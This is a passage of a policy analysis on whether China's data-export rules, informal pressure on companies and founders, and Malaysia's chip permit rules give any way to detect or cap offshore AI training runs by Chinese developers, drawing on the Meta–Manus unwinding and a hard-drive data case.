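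Free-trade zones may list the data that needs one of the three procedures, and data not on a zone's list can leave China without them. Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* has a chapter on AI training data that is more lenient than the national rules. Text for model training needs an assessment once it contains sensitive personal information about 100,000 people, and images or audio need one at 50,000 people. The national threshold is 10,000. The chapter doesn't list non-sensitive personal information used for training, so on a literal reading a company could export any amount of it. The chapter doesn't cover video either, which presumably stays under the national thresholds.

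Another entry in the same chapter could reach much further. It classifies a developer's research output as important data if it is valuable, sensitive and bears on the industry's competitiveness, and it lists algorithm source code and base-model data as examples. A broad reading would require a Beijing developer to get the CAC's approval before uploading its own training code to Johor, even if it trained only on public text. But a note to the chapter defines training data as the personal and important data in the samples used to train a model, and source code is not a sample. I expect most developers' lawyers to rely on the note.

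Beijing has extended its negative list for data exports to companies registered anywhere in the city, and other free-trade zones may refer to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *China’s New CBDT Regime*. A company has to file before using the list. Under the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）申报指南（2026版）* (2026), district officials check the papers within ten working days and pass them to the city's CAC office, which reviews them with the commerce and data bureaus.

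Since 20 August 2026, holders of important data have also had to assess their risks every year and report to their regulator in China within 20 working days, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules*. The assessment covers data that a company entrusts to outsiders and risks specific to AI, so a company that reports truthfully might disclose a foreign data centre that the investment agencies did not know about.

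### What the laws ask of a foreign subsidiary

All three laws apply to some conduct abroad. The Personal Information Protection Law covers a foreign company that handles information about people in China to offer them products or services, or to analyse their behaviour. Such a company must set up an office or appoint a representative in China and give the authorities its contact details. A Singapore subsidiary that trains a chatbot on Chinese users' conversations and offers it to those users therefore has duties under Chinese law. It has no such duties when it trains on Indonesian users' posts for an app it sells in Indonesia.

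The other two laws apply mainly after the fact. The Data Security Law lets China pursue anyone abroad whose handling of data harms its national security, the public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026, lets China pursue foreigners who endanger its network security and, in serious cases, freeze their assets. Neither clause requires a foreign subsidiary to register a training run or report its size.

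The standard contract is of more practical use to the CAC, because the foreign recipient promises to answer its questions, cooperate with its inspections and obey its decisions. A Kuala Lumpur company that signs the contract agrees to supervision that the CAC could not otherwise impose on it in Malaysia. Inspectors would still need Malaysia's consent to visit, but they could ask for documents and hold the Chinese exporter responsible if the company sent none. The promise concerns the handling of personal information, so the company could reasonably refuse to say how many chips it was using.

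### Sorting a training set

A large language model's training set usually mixes material from several sources, each with its own legal position:

| Material | Usual status | What it needs before leaving China |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text gathered in China | Personal information about the people it names | An assessment if it covers 1 million people; possibly nothing under Beijing's list |
| Licensed books | Mostly neither personal nor important | Usually nothing |
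| Synthetic data (text or images that a model generates) | Neither, unless it repeats real people's details | Usually nothing |
| Logs of Chinese users | Personal and often sensitive | An assessment once it includes sensitive information about 10,000 people |
| Data collected abroad | Exempt if it only passes through China | Nothing, unless the company adds Chinese personal or important data |

The export rules are awkward to apply to web text. Chinese law allows reasonable use of information that people have already made public, but the 2024 provisions contain no exemption for sending it abroad. A large crawl of the Chinese web would easily name a million people, so on a strict reading a developer needs an assessment to send one to Johor. The developer can avoid this by having its Singapore subsidiary download the text straight to Malaysia, for example from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation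 that gives away an archive of billions of web pages. The developer then never holds that copy in China.

Developers have much less freedom to export user logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, so a popular service would quickly pass the threshold for sensitive information. The developer would also have to tell its users about the transfer and normally get their separate consent. Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous if its contents still identify the user.

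Synthetic data and model weights can carry personal information out of China less visibly. According to Geopolitechs, the risk-assessment rules of August 2026 list "model memorization" as a danger, which means that a model may repeat parts of its training data. If a company trained a model in China on Chinese users' logs and then sent the weights to Frankfurt, the weights might contain some of those users' details. No published rule settles whether sending them would count as exporting personal information.

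A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by doing the long first stage of training in Johor on public text, then bringing the weights back to China and finishing the model there on its users' data. The ban on sending private data abroad that industry insiders described to the Financial Times is stricter than the law. But a company that would need consent from every user and then an official assessment may find it simpler to treat the transfer as forbidden.

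### What the engineers should have declared

Any duty to declare the spreadsheets, images and video clips on the four engineers' hard drives fell on their employer. Whether there was such a duty depends on what the drives held, and the published account does not show whose data it was.

If the data consisted of product photographs, licensed films and price tables, the employer probably didn't need to file anything with the CAC or get its approval. If the data included non-sensitive personal information about 300,000 people, the employer should have signed a standard contract with the recipient and filed it with the CAC's provincial office, which for a Beijing company is the city's office. If it covered a million people, or included sensitive information about 10,000, the employer should have applied to the national CAC through that office and waited for a decision. Dividing the records among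 four suitcases would not have changed these requirements, because the count is cumulative and the CAC forbids companies to split a transfer to stay below a threshold.

A Beijing company might have used the city's list to avoid some of this. The version then in force, the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024), had the same higher thresholds for images and text and also left out video. The company could therefore have needed two procedures for the data in one suitcase, one under the city's list for the images and one under the national rules for the video.

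An exporter applying for an assessment has to examine the purpose, scope and method of the transfer, the volume and sensitivity of the data, how the recipient will handle the data, and whether the recipient can protect it. Under the CAC's template for the report, the exporter also states where it plans to store the data abroad, including the data centre. Officials would have learned from an application which company was sending what images to which data centre in Malaysia, and that the purpose was to train a model. They could have learned this in time, since an assessment should take no more than 45 working days and the engineers spent over eight weeks preparing.

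Chinese regulators might also have learned that the developer had moved the lease from its Singapore subsidiary to its new Kuala Lumpur company. A data export approval covers a particular recipient, and the CAC will extend it only if the recipient, purpose and scope stay the same, according to Hunton's *China Publishes Official Q&A on Administrative Policies for Cross-Border Data Transfers*. If the Kuala Lumpur company had taken over the data as well as the lease, the developer would probably have had to tell the CAC.

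The CAC would not have learned about the 300 servers or the type of chip from the application, because an exporter does not have to describe the recipient's computing power. The CAC also would not have heard about the weights that the engineers brought home.

The export rules apply in nearly the same way whether the developer owns the cluster or rents it from an intermediary, because the developer sends the data out of China in both cases. A company that has moved its data and staff to Singapore exports no data from China, but it still has duties under the Personal Information Protection Law if it serves Chinese users.

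### Assessments, refusals and fines

The CAC handles few cases. Chik's *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers*, published by EMEA Tribune, reports that it had completed 285 assessments and recorded 1,071 contracts by December 2024. It adds that applicants failed 27 of the assessments, mostly because of missing consent. By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 assessments, 44 of which involved important data, according to MLex's *China completes 298 data-export security assessments by March, regulator says* (2025).

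Seven of those 44 applications failed, but the CAC held back a larger share of the data. It approved only 325 of the 509 items of important data that the applications covered, or 64%. It seems willing to approve a project but not all of its data, which would let it keep certain material out of a training set without stopping the training run.

The system was much slower before the 2024 provisions. Officials said the CAC had approved only about a quarter of applications, according to China Economic Review's *China yet to approve around 75% of data export applications*. The new thresholds cut monthly assessments by about 60% and contract filings by about half, Morrison Foerster reports, and the average assessment now takes under 30 working days. This helped companies considerably, but the CAC no longer sees many smaller transfers.

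Morrison Foerster knew of no penalties under the new regime by mid-2025. The two cases described here came later, and neither concerned AI training. In September 2025, Chinese police announced that they had penalised Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' information to France without using any of the three routes. On 13 June 2026, the CAC's Shanghai office announced a fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the travel company Ctrip, which had exported personal information without the required assessment, as 每日经济新闻 reported. That is the largest fine so far for a data export, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026), though the law allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases.

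China's data export rules depend on companies declaring their own transfers. A regulator could guess that Ctrip and Dior were sending data abroad because they are well known and have millions of customers, but a small developer carrying training data out in a few suitcases is harder to notice. According to Yicai Global's *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global* (2026), the Chinese lawyer Gu Zhaoqin points out that goods pass through customs but data has no equivalent checkpoint, and thinks small and medium-sized private companies are the most exposed.

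### Whether data rules give early warning of a training run

There is a reasonable case that China's data export rules give it legal reach over AI training abroad. A developer that wants to train abroad on Chinese medical records or chatbot logs must first apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for an assessment, stating the purpose of the export and who will receive the data. The CAC can refuse. This requirement applies even when the developer leases its chips, which the investment agencies probably miss.

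The training runs that matter most for a cap on training are the least likely to need data exported from China. The long first stage of training a frontier language model uses mostly public text, code and synthetic data, much of which a foreign subsidiary can gather for itself. ByteDance could add posts from TikTok's foreign users without sending anything out of China. A developer could train a very large model in Johor this way without ever having a reason to contact the CAC.

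Even a full declaration would say little about the size of a run. Suppose a company declares 15 trillion tokens of text, which at about four bytes each would take up 60 terabytes and fit on the engineers' drives. Using the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters would take

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations,

while one with 500 billion, all in use at once, would take about 4.5 × 10²⁵. The second run is about 70 times as large and well past the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but the two declarations could be identical.

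Data law is most likely to reach a training run on public text through the source code entry in Beijing's list. If the CAC enforced the broad reading of that entry, developers in Beijing would need approval before sending their training code abroad, whatever data they used. There is little sign that the CAC has done so. The first version of the list, from 2024, contained the same entry, but by March 2025 the CAC had assessed only 44 applications involving important data across all industries in China.

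## Influence over parent companies, founders and engineers

China's rules on investment, technology and data all depend heavily on companies declaring what they do. Officials can also question or instruct companies and their staff directly, often without citing any law. They can call an executive to a meeting, question an engineer at home in Hangzhou or tell a company which chips to avoid. In 2026 Beijing combined this kind of pressure with a formal order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore. No public case shows officials using such pressure to count the chips in a foreign cluster or to halt a training run there.

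### Party committees and state shareholdings

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution generally requires a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, and company law obliges companies to provide the conditions it needs to operate. In a state-owned company, the party committee has a formal part in major decisions. In a private company, its duties are vaguer. It promotes party policy and monitors whether the company obeys the law. Much of its practical influence comes from its members, who may include senior managers.

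Managers who also hold party posts could learn about a foreign cluster through their ordinary jobs. A party secretary who is also a vice-president might see the budget for rented chips in Johor, and could tell officials about it or press colleagues to end the lease. The foreign subsidiary is less likely to have a party committee, since its staff may be mostly Malaysian and include no party members.

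There is little evidence of party committees reaching into foreign subsidiaries. In a 2023 lawsuit, a former ByteDance engineering executive in the United States alleged that party committee members had access to TikTok users' data, including data on protesters in Hong Kong. ByteDance denied this, and the allegation remains unproven. There is stronger evidence that a Chinese parent's staff can access a foreign business's data. ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that employees, some of them in China, had looked up data from American journalists' TikTok accounts while trying to trace leaks. Those employees were working for the company, not the government, but an official with a hold over such employees could try to use the same access. A training cluster's logs would often be easier to get than user data, because the parent's own engineers may be running the cluster.

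State bodies also own small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares, in some technology groups. In 2021 a company owned by three state entities, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou in January 2023.

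These stakes give the state a say over online content in China, but they are poorly suited to monitoring computing abroad. A state-appointed director of ByteDance's Beijing company can ask for that company's records, which would mention a cluster in Johor only if the company paid for it or employed the people using it. The director has no vote on a lease signed by a Singapore subsidiary in a separate branch of the group. There is no public sign that any state-appointed director has used a board seat to find out about computing abroad or to block it.

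### Summonses and secret requests

Chinese regulators regularly summon companies to what they call interviews, where officials ask questions, give warnings and explain what they expect. Executives know that official action can follow. In November 2020, for example, regulators summoned Jack Ma and other leaders of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's record share offering the next day.

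Summoning the company would be the quickest way for officials to find out about a large offshore training run. They could, for example, ask Alibaba to list every foreign site where it uses more than 10,000 chips and explain what each is for. Officials can easily bring the main companies together. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all attended the July 2026 talks on model exports, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

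Officials first need a reason to contact a smaller company. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had already named both companies publicly. Chinese officials may have known about the data before that, but the order of events suggests that a foreign company's disclosure prompted them to act. A developer renting 300 servers under another company's name is unlikely to attract such publicity.

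The National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives some agencies a stronger basis for requesting help. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help, and people who obstruct them risk up to 15 days in detention. An agency could demand a cluster's usage records from the parent company, or from an engineer posted to Johor who is a Chinese citizen. Lawyers disagree about whether the law binds a subsidiary incorporated abroad, but an agency can usually avoid that question by asking the parent company. The dispute grew out of foreign governments' worries about Huawei's equipment.

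It is hard to know how often agencies use these powers, because a company that received a demand would have to keep it secret. No public case involves training records. The law does not require companies to report regularly, so an agency that wanted to track offshore compute from month to month would have to make repeated demands and treat the task as intelligence work.

### Guidance on Nvidia chips

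Beijing's handling of Nvidia's chips is the best evidence that large companies follow instructions that are not in any published rule. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegations, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

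In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported that month that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. Apart from the summons to Nvidia, which the CAC announced, this account depends on unnamed sources, but it fits Beijing's later limits on buying the H200.

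None of these reports describes a ban on using Nvidia chips abroad. The limit on ByteDance, as worded, could cover any new data centre, but ByteDance doesn't seem to have read it that way, since four months later it was planning its large Malaysian cluster with Aolani. Tencent signed its Japanese cloud contract in December 2025, and Beijing reportedly preferred companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland.

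By November 2026 Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve more Nvidia capacity because they worried that Washington would restrict their remote use of the chips, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). This makes a general Chinese ban on renting Nvidia chips abroad unlikely, though officials could have warned an individual company in private.

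The companies' obedience at home is weaker evidence of what they would do if Beijing told them to stop training abroad. They gave up Nvidia chips in China while they could still rent better ones in Malaysia. Losing the rented chips as well would hurt them far more, and some might try to hide a cluster instead of closing it.

### Manus leaves China

Manus is the main test of Beijing's reach over a relocated company. Xiao Hong founded the business in 2022, and its parent, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it released an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding, which Chinese state media celebrated as the next DeepSeek. A month later the US venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at $500 million, according to Caixin Global's *China orders reversal of Meta’s $2 billion Manus deal* (2026).

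Other US investors criticised Benchmark for investing in Manus, and the US Treasury Department reportedly looked into the investment, according to Axios' *China may crack down on "Singapore-washed" tech companies* (2026). Manus already had a Cayman Islands parent, but Axios describes it as otherwise a Chinese company at that point.

The founders moved the business to Singapore that summer. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) reports that they transferred operational control from the Chinese company to a Singaporean one and took 40 core engineers with them. They laid off the rest of the 120 staff.

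In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion. Manus pledged to cut its remaining ties to China, and Meta said no Chinese ownership would be left. On 8 January 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) confirmed that it was investigating whether Manus had complied with export control and overseas investment laws. The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a deal that goes to the heart* (2026) describes Chinese regulators as "watching from the sidelines" until then. Manus had by then been in Singapore for about six months.

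In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them not to leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report based on accounts from three people with knowledge of the matter. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) adds that they could still travel within China.

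Chinese officials would have needed Singapore's help to hold Xiao and Ji there. The two men came to Beijing, perhaps hoping to save the deal, and officials could hold them there without another country's consent.

### The order of 27 April

The NDRC's decision was one sentence long. It prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the acquisition (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). It did not name Meta (OPB, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*) and gave no reasons.

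The office that issued the order handles security reviews of foreign investment. The US law firm O'Melveny therefore infers, in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), that the legal basis was the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) also placed the decision under that review system. O'Melveny says officials had never before used the measures to reverse a completed deal.

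The measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China. Foreign investors must file before they gain control of a business in certain fields, including key technologies and important internet services. Control can mean a majority of the shares, or enough influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes a review in three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days. Officials can also review a deal that nobody filed, prohibit it, and make the parties undo it.

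Formally, though, Meta had bought a Singapore company, and the measures concern investment in China. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, answers that Chinese regulators look at substance. Because Manus's founders and engineers had developed much of its technology in China, regulators could treat the business as Chinese even after the move. O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" rather than a company, so the NDRC did not have to identify the Chinese business that Meta had acquired. The parties had little chance of testing the argument in court, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes these security decisions final.

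MOFCOM's original lines of inquiry would have been less useful for undoing the sale. Officials can punish an unlicensed export of technology or data, but O'Melveny explains that those rules don't let them reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have allowed a reversal, but only after a long review, with evidence of harm to competition and published reasons.

The measures that did work would be poorly suited to stopping a training run, because they apply when a foreigner invests in a business that Beijing regards as Chinese. If a relocated company stays independent and rents 8,000 chips in Johor, the NDRC has no acquisition to prohibit. It might be able to intervene when the company next sells shares to foreigners, if the buyers gain enough influence to count as having control, but the model could be finished by then.

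### How Meta gave Manus back

Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", but began to unwind it. In early June it shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus's early backers, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), then arranged to buy the company back for the $2 billion Meta had paid.

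The investors who bought Manus back got a good price. Its annual revenue had grown from about $100 million to between $400 million and $500 million, according to OFweek's *一觉醒来，Manus要被国内大佬买回来了* (2026). Benchmark stayed out of the buyback, which left the Chinese investors with a larger share than before.

Manus told users on 11 August that it would delete some data created since Meta took over on 29 December, citing unspecified regulatory requirements, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 1 September it became independent again, led by Xiao, Ji and their co-founder Zhang Tao, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). The next month it raised more than $500 million and said it would hire in China and abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

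Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture registered in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). OFweek links the plan to a possible share listing in Hong Kong. A Chinese joint venture with foreign subsidiaries would have to report its overseas investments to Chinese officials, so the move would give them some of the routine information they lost when Manus left China.

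Meta had reasons to comply beyond the order itself. The penalties Zhou mentions for defying a security decision include marks against a company's credit record, which would matter little to a company whose social networks China already blocks. But Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. Two of the people it had paid for in the deal were in China and could not leave. The investors who had to take back the acquired company included Chinese groups with much to lose at home. Singapore did not stand in the way either. According to a Caixin headline, it said that the affair had not broken its laws and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

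Beijing would have much less leverage over a company if its founders stayed out of China, its investors were foreign and no buyer had Chinese revenue to protect. The Manus deal was also easy to discover because the company was famous, its move was public and Meta announced the purchase. Nothing published about the review suggests that officials knew or asked how much computing power Manus used. They could undo the $2 billion sale without that information, but they would need it to enforce a cap on training.

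### MiroMind and the founders who took note

Officials also talked to MiroMind, which was founded by the Chinese gaming billionaire Chen Tianqiao and employs more than 60 scientists in places including Singapore, Tokyo and Seattle. Chen said in Bloomberg's *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI startup after warning on Manus* that officials cautioned his team in March 2026 against moving technology out of China on its own initiative. The Washington Post's sources instead described an order not to send talent and research out of the country, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites.

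Chen says he settled the matter by separating MiroMind's Chinese and foreign businesses. Staff may no longer share information or code across the border, and few people, data or assets move between the two sides. MiroMind then suspended its services in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau from 12 May, citing "business adjustments", according to OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao’s MiroMind halts China services*.

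If the separation works as Chen describes, officials have kept MiroMind's Chinese research in China but lost much of their hold over the rest of the company. Employees in Beijing would know little about what their colleagues in Seattle are training, and the foreign side would need nothing from China that officials could withhold. Chen has lived abroad for 16 years, so a travel ban like the one imposed on Manus's founders would be harder to use on him.

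Yang and Osawa report in *China’s Probe of Meta’s Manus Purchase Sends Startups Scrambling* that the Manus investigation led some other founders to consider leaving China or moving part of their operations to Singapore. DIGITIMES reports that many founders now prefer to incorporate abroad from the start, and that start-ups were moving technical staff and data centres to Singapore and the United States. A company that starts abroad has no Chinese business to transfer and no Chinese parent for a regulator to summon, but its founders may still have family and former colleagues in China.

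### Travel limits on AI staff

Beijing has been making it harder for AI specialists to leave China. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 people working on strategically important AI projects at private companies needed official permission to go abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) lists Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. Some companies asked senior researchers to hand in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

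These limits were informal, and most of what is known about them comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Since 15 September 2026, published border rules have given officials a clearer legal basis. Officials can stop people from leaving if they suspect them of putting China's industry or technology at risk by breaking rules on exports or technology trade, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips, as Internetua's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relays. A founder abroad whose family is still in China would have good reason to answer a summons.

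The curbs make a move like Manus's much harder, since a company relocating 40 engineers would now need permission for many of them. They could also have exposed the hard-drive trip, if the four engineers were important enough to need approval. An application to travel to Kuala Lumpur would have given officials a reason to ask what the engineers planned to do there.

The travel curbs matter much less for training abroad. An engineer in Hangzhou can run a cluster in Johor remotely, and the company can send junior staff or hire locally for on-site work. Reports attribute the curbs to concerns about technology leaks and foreign companies hiring away researchers. None describes officials refusing permission to travel in order to stop a training run.

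### Whether informal power fills the gaps

Gaps in the filing rules may hardly matter, because few companies can afford a very large training run. Most of those known to train abroad have their headquarters, senior engineers and main customers in China, and they depend on officials for permits, share listings and access to the domestic market. Even if ByteDance never has to report its lease with Aolani in an investment filing, an official can telephone the company and ask about it.

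The law firm O'Melveny, which advises on such deals, tells clients to assume that any AI venture with Chinese origins may still be within Beijing's reach, even if it has left China. In *China-shedding and Southeast Asia’s regulatory challenge*, published by Singapore's RSIS, Stefanie Kam expects Beijing to treat offshore AI companies as a security matter even when their deals are commercially sound.

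The opposing view is that officials use informal power on things they already know about and want to stop. They intervened in the Manus sale after Meta announced it, and they opened the DeepSeek and Moonshot investigation after Anthropic named the companies. Their power over offshore training is still untested, because Beijing has mostly been content for companies to use Nvidia chips abroad. Nobody outside the government can tell whether officials know the full extent of this training and tolerate it, or have never tried to find out.

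I think the first view is right about the largest groups. Officials could get a usable estimate of the size of a ByteDance cluster within days by asking, whether the company owns or leases it, and could probably have the training stopped. But the estimate would come from the company, and officials in Beijing would have no independent count to check it against. A false answer at an informal meeting may carry no clear penalty. Officials would also have to ask again whenever the company signed a new lease.

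The second view fits the smaller and better hidden arrangements. Regulators could have pressured the developer in the hard-drive case as easily as any company in China, but they would first have had to learn of the arrangement. An intermediary makes regulators' questions easier to evade. If officials asked a Speedmatrix customer which foreign clusters it leased, the customer could truthfully leave out machines that Speedmatrix held. Officials would have to ask about every chip the customer used, regardless of who had signed for it. Influence over a relocated company depends on who and what it left in China. Xiao and Ji went to Beijing when the NDRC asked them to, but a founder with no family, money or customers in China could decline and continue training.

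## What host countries require and what they know

Chinese officials could learn about an offshore cluster from the host government as well as from the company using it. Malaysian officials, unlike Chinese ones, can enter a data centre in Johor, count the chips and demand records. But governments seldom need to know what a data centre computes or for whom. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that officials did not even know who was importing Nvidia's chips.

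### Malaysia's permit rule

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) has required permits to move advanced AI chips out of the country or through it. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) presents the requirement as a way to close gaps while the ministry considers adding the chips to its permanent list of controlled goods. The rule's current legal basis is section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods not on the list.

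The thresholds are in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). The main one concerns a chip's total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores

1,000 × 16 = 16,000,

far above the limit of 4,800. Some weaker chips also qualify if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon. The thresholds match those in the US rules of October 2023, so the H20, at about 2,370, falls just outside the Malaysian rule.

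The directive also covers servers that contain such chips. MITI's announcement mentioned only chips of US origin, but the thresholds don't depend on origin, so a powerful Chinese chip would also meet them.

The rule covers export, transit and transhipment, including in free-trade zones. Export means taking the chips out of Malaysia. Transit means bringing them in on the way to another country, and transhipment means moving them from one ship or aircraft to another under a single shipping document.

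A company re-exporting chips from Malaysia must notify the trade ministry, MITI, at least 30 days ahead. If officials allow the shipment, the company applies for a permit and attaches a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated. For Nvidia's chips that would normally be a US licence, so Malaysia is largely checking that the US government has approved the shipment.

It is less clear who has to give notice. The directive applies the duty to anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that the chips will be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. An exporter sending H100s to a video company in Shanghai could argue that it had no such suspicion. But MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells exporters to submit a form for every chip that meets the thresholds, and the announcement said that all such exports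 needed a permit. Relying on the directive's narrower wording would therefore be a considerable risk.

According to the guideline, a company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $4.8 million). An individual faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. The maximums are halved for those who act without intent or knowledge. Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* gave the same figures as minimums, but exporters will presumably follow the ministry's current guideline. At the price in Megaspeed's records, the largest corporate fine would buy one and a half GB300 racks, so prison is probably the stronger deterrent.

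MITI has worked with Washington on the rule from early on. MITI's *Announcements* (2025) include an invitation to an October 2025 workshop with the US State Department. The workshop was aimed at freight forwarders, who are now legally liable for the shipments they handle.

### Chips that stay in Malaysia

The export form for chips covers almost everything an official would want to know about a training cluster. The exporter must state the model and number of chips, the end user's name and address, the end use, and whether the end user is a military body or under sanctions. Under the guideline, companies should look out for newly established buyers, shell companies and an "unusually high number of chips for a data center without clear purpose".

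None of this applies to chips that enter Malaysia and stay there. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to tell the government who their end users are, as Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. A company can import 10,000 H100s, install them in Johor and rent them to a developer in Hangzhou without filling in the form, because it needs a permit only if it sends the chips out of Malaysia.

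The finished model can also leave without a permit, because the directive lists only chips and the machines that contain them. The Strategic Trade Act could in principle cover the model, since it defines exports to include sending technology abroad electronically, and technology to include software and technical data. The Act also covers offences by people outside Malaysia who send controlled technology through equipment in the country. But MITI would have to add model weights to its controls, and lawyers might still dispute whether weights fit a definition written for blueprints and manuals.

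The hard-drive case drew attention to this gap before the permit rule existed. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* pointed out that local operators could rent computing power to almost any client. It proposed that they verify clients' identities, log where training data came from and flag sensitive uses. The permit rule MITI issued soon afterwards required none of these. *MITI directive on export transshipment and transit of advanced artificial intelligence chips*, a note by the Malaysian law firm DNH, mentions further amendments to the Act proposed for 2026.

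Nvidia may know more about these customers than the Malaysian government does. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. At the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts each, that half could power about 500,000 H100s. The number in use is certainly lower, because much of the capacity runs ordinary cloud services, but Malaysian officials have no records to calculate it from.

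### What the other approvals record

A data centre needs several approvals before it opens. They come from different authorities, each concerned with its own part of the project:

| Approval | Main authority | What the records show | What they show about tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | Local council, often with the state government | Owner, site and buildings | Usually nothing |
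| Electricity supply | The power company and the energy ministry | Capacity reserved and power used | The site's total use, without dividing it among tenants |
| Water supply | State water company and the national water regulator | Expected and actual use | Nothing |
| Investment approval and tax incentives | Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) | Investor, spending and type of project | Some tenants' names |

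Electricity gives the best idea of a site's size. The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) reports that data-centre projects had approval for 12.3 gigawatts by August 2026. That is nearly nine times the 1.4 gigawatts in Teoh's report, and the government expects demand to reach only 8.39 gigawatts by 2030. Operators have an incentive to reserve more than they need. The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026) reports that the government plans to charge them for capacity they don't use, which should bring reservations closer to real plans. Even an accurate figure would not distinguish a Chinese training cluster from an American company's web servers at the same site.

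MIDA comes closest to recording which companies are inside a data centre. Tan reports that in November 2026 the government checked MIDA's records and said Megaspeed's Indonesian company was neither an operator nor a tenant in Malaysia. MIDA must therefore have some list of tenants. Officials had also visited data centres where Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was a tenant. They knew Speedmatrix's name and where it kept its machines, but had no routine way to find out that Alibaba might be using them.

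These records would be most useful for finding a cluster that a Chinese company owns, since Alibaba's data centres appear under the name of an Alibaba company. With a leased cluster, officials would see the operator and perhaps the Chinese group's subsidiary. In the hard-drive case, they might have found a Kuala Lumpur company with Malaysian directors renting space in someone else's building. A relocated company would look like any other foreign customer.

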